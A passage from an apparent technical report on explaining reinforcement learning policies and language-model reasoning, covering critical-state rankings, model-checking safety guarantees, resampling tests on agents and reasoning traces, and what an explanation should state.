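Suppose 50 runs through a state pass and 50 fail, and the policy's own action was in use in 40 of the passes and 10 of the failures. One of their four formulas then gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, while a state where the choice makes no difference scores 0.5. (As printed, the formulas look for causes of failure and would give 0.2, so passes and failures have to swap places.)

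To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues keep the policy's actions only in the top-ranked states and use the default elsewhere. The table shows how much of the policy must be kept to recover 90% of the original reward.

| Task | States kept, by ranking | States kept, at random | Steps that use the policy, by ranking | Steps that use the policy, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
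| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The method looks better when measured by share of states than by share of steps. In Demon Attack, a fifth of the states account for nearly every step, so the simplified policy is almost the same as the original. The method never reached 90% in six of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of the other 17 the policy still chose at least 84% of the actions. Pouget and colleagues did not test whether the rankings help people. Luss and Dhurandhar's *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better understanding in a user study of a different method, which groups states by how the policy moves between them and picks a few from each group.

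A single decision may matter only in combination with others. Levin and Chockler (2023) therefore rank groups of states in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*. Their method clearly outperformed the earlier ranking in the games Bowling and Krull, but results elsewhere were mixed, and they recommend trying several methods.

In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use the idea to derive safety guarantees. They need a model of the environment with all its transition probabilities. For every state, they compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. They rank states by how much the highest probability depends on the next action, look up what the policy does in the top-ranked states, fix those actions and recompute both probabilities. If a state's lowest probability is high enough, the policy is safe from that state, whatever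 it does in the states they haven't looked up.

In a gridworld with 196 states, 33 lookups were enough to classify 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe. In a drone task with 25,517 states, the method found 775 states from which the policy for the strongest wind was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues tested only a fifth of each cluster of similar states. This needs up to five times fewer tests but no longer guarantees finding all unsafe behaviour.

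As this report reads it, the version without clusters produces a new kind of sufficient reason, made up of the policy's decisions rather than features or tokens. The decisions that were looked up guarantee that the safety property holds, whatever the other decisions are, though the set need not be minimal.

Model checking can score features too. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) disconnects one input of a treatment policy and scores it by the resulting change in the probability of survival. Disconnecting an input is the same as setting it to zero, so the score depends on zero being a sensible baseline.

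Similar tests now exist for language models. *CARL* (2025) resampled the actions of a search agent in 294 states from 70 tasks. This barely changed the outcome in over half the states, but the reward varied a lot in about a tenth. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled a model's reasoning from a given sentence onwards and compared the final answers. Sentences containing plans or doubts affected the answers more than those containing recalled facts or calculations. But a model may write a removed idea again a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore also measured the effect when the idea is absent from the entire reasoning trace.

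All such rankings need a comparison with chance. *Learning When to Think* (2026) compares each set of supposedly critical decisions with ten random sets of the same size. It also points out that changing a decision leads the policy into different states, so the measured effect includes everything that happens afterwards.

### What an explanation should state

An explanation of a generated text or a policy's run should come with four pieces of information:

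- **Target:** the next token, the exact text or action sequence, a named property and the procedure that tests it, or a probability.
- **Horizon:** the number of tokens or actions covered, and whether earlier output was held fixed or generated again.
- **Left-out parts:** deleted, set to a stated baseline, drawn from a stated distribution, or free to take every value that a stated rule allows.
- **Guarantee:** a proof and its assumptions, or a test with the number of trials, failures and candidate sets. If there is neither, the explanation should say so.
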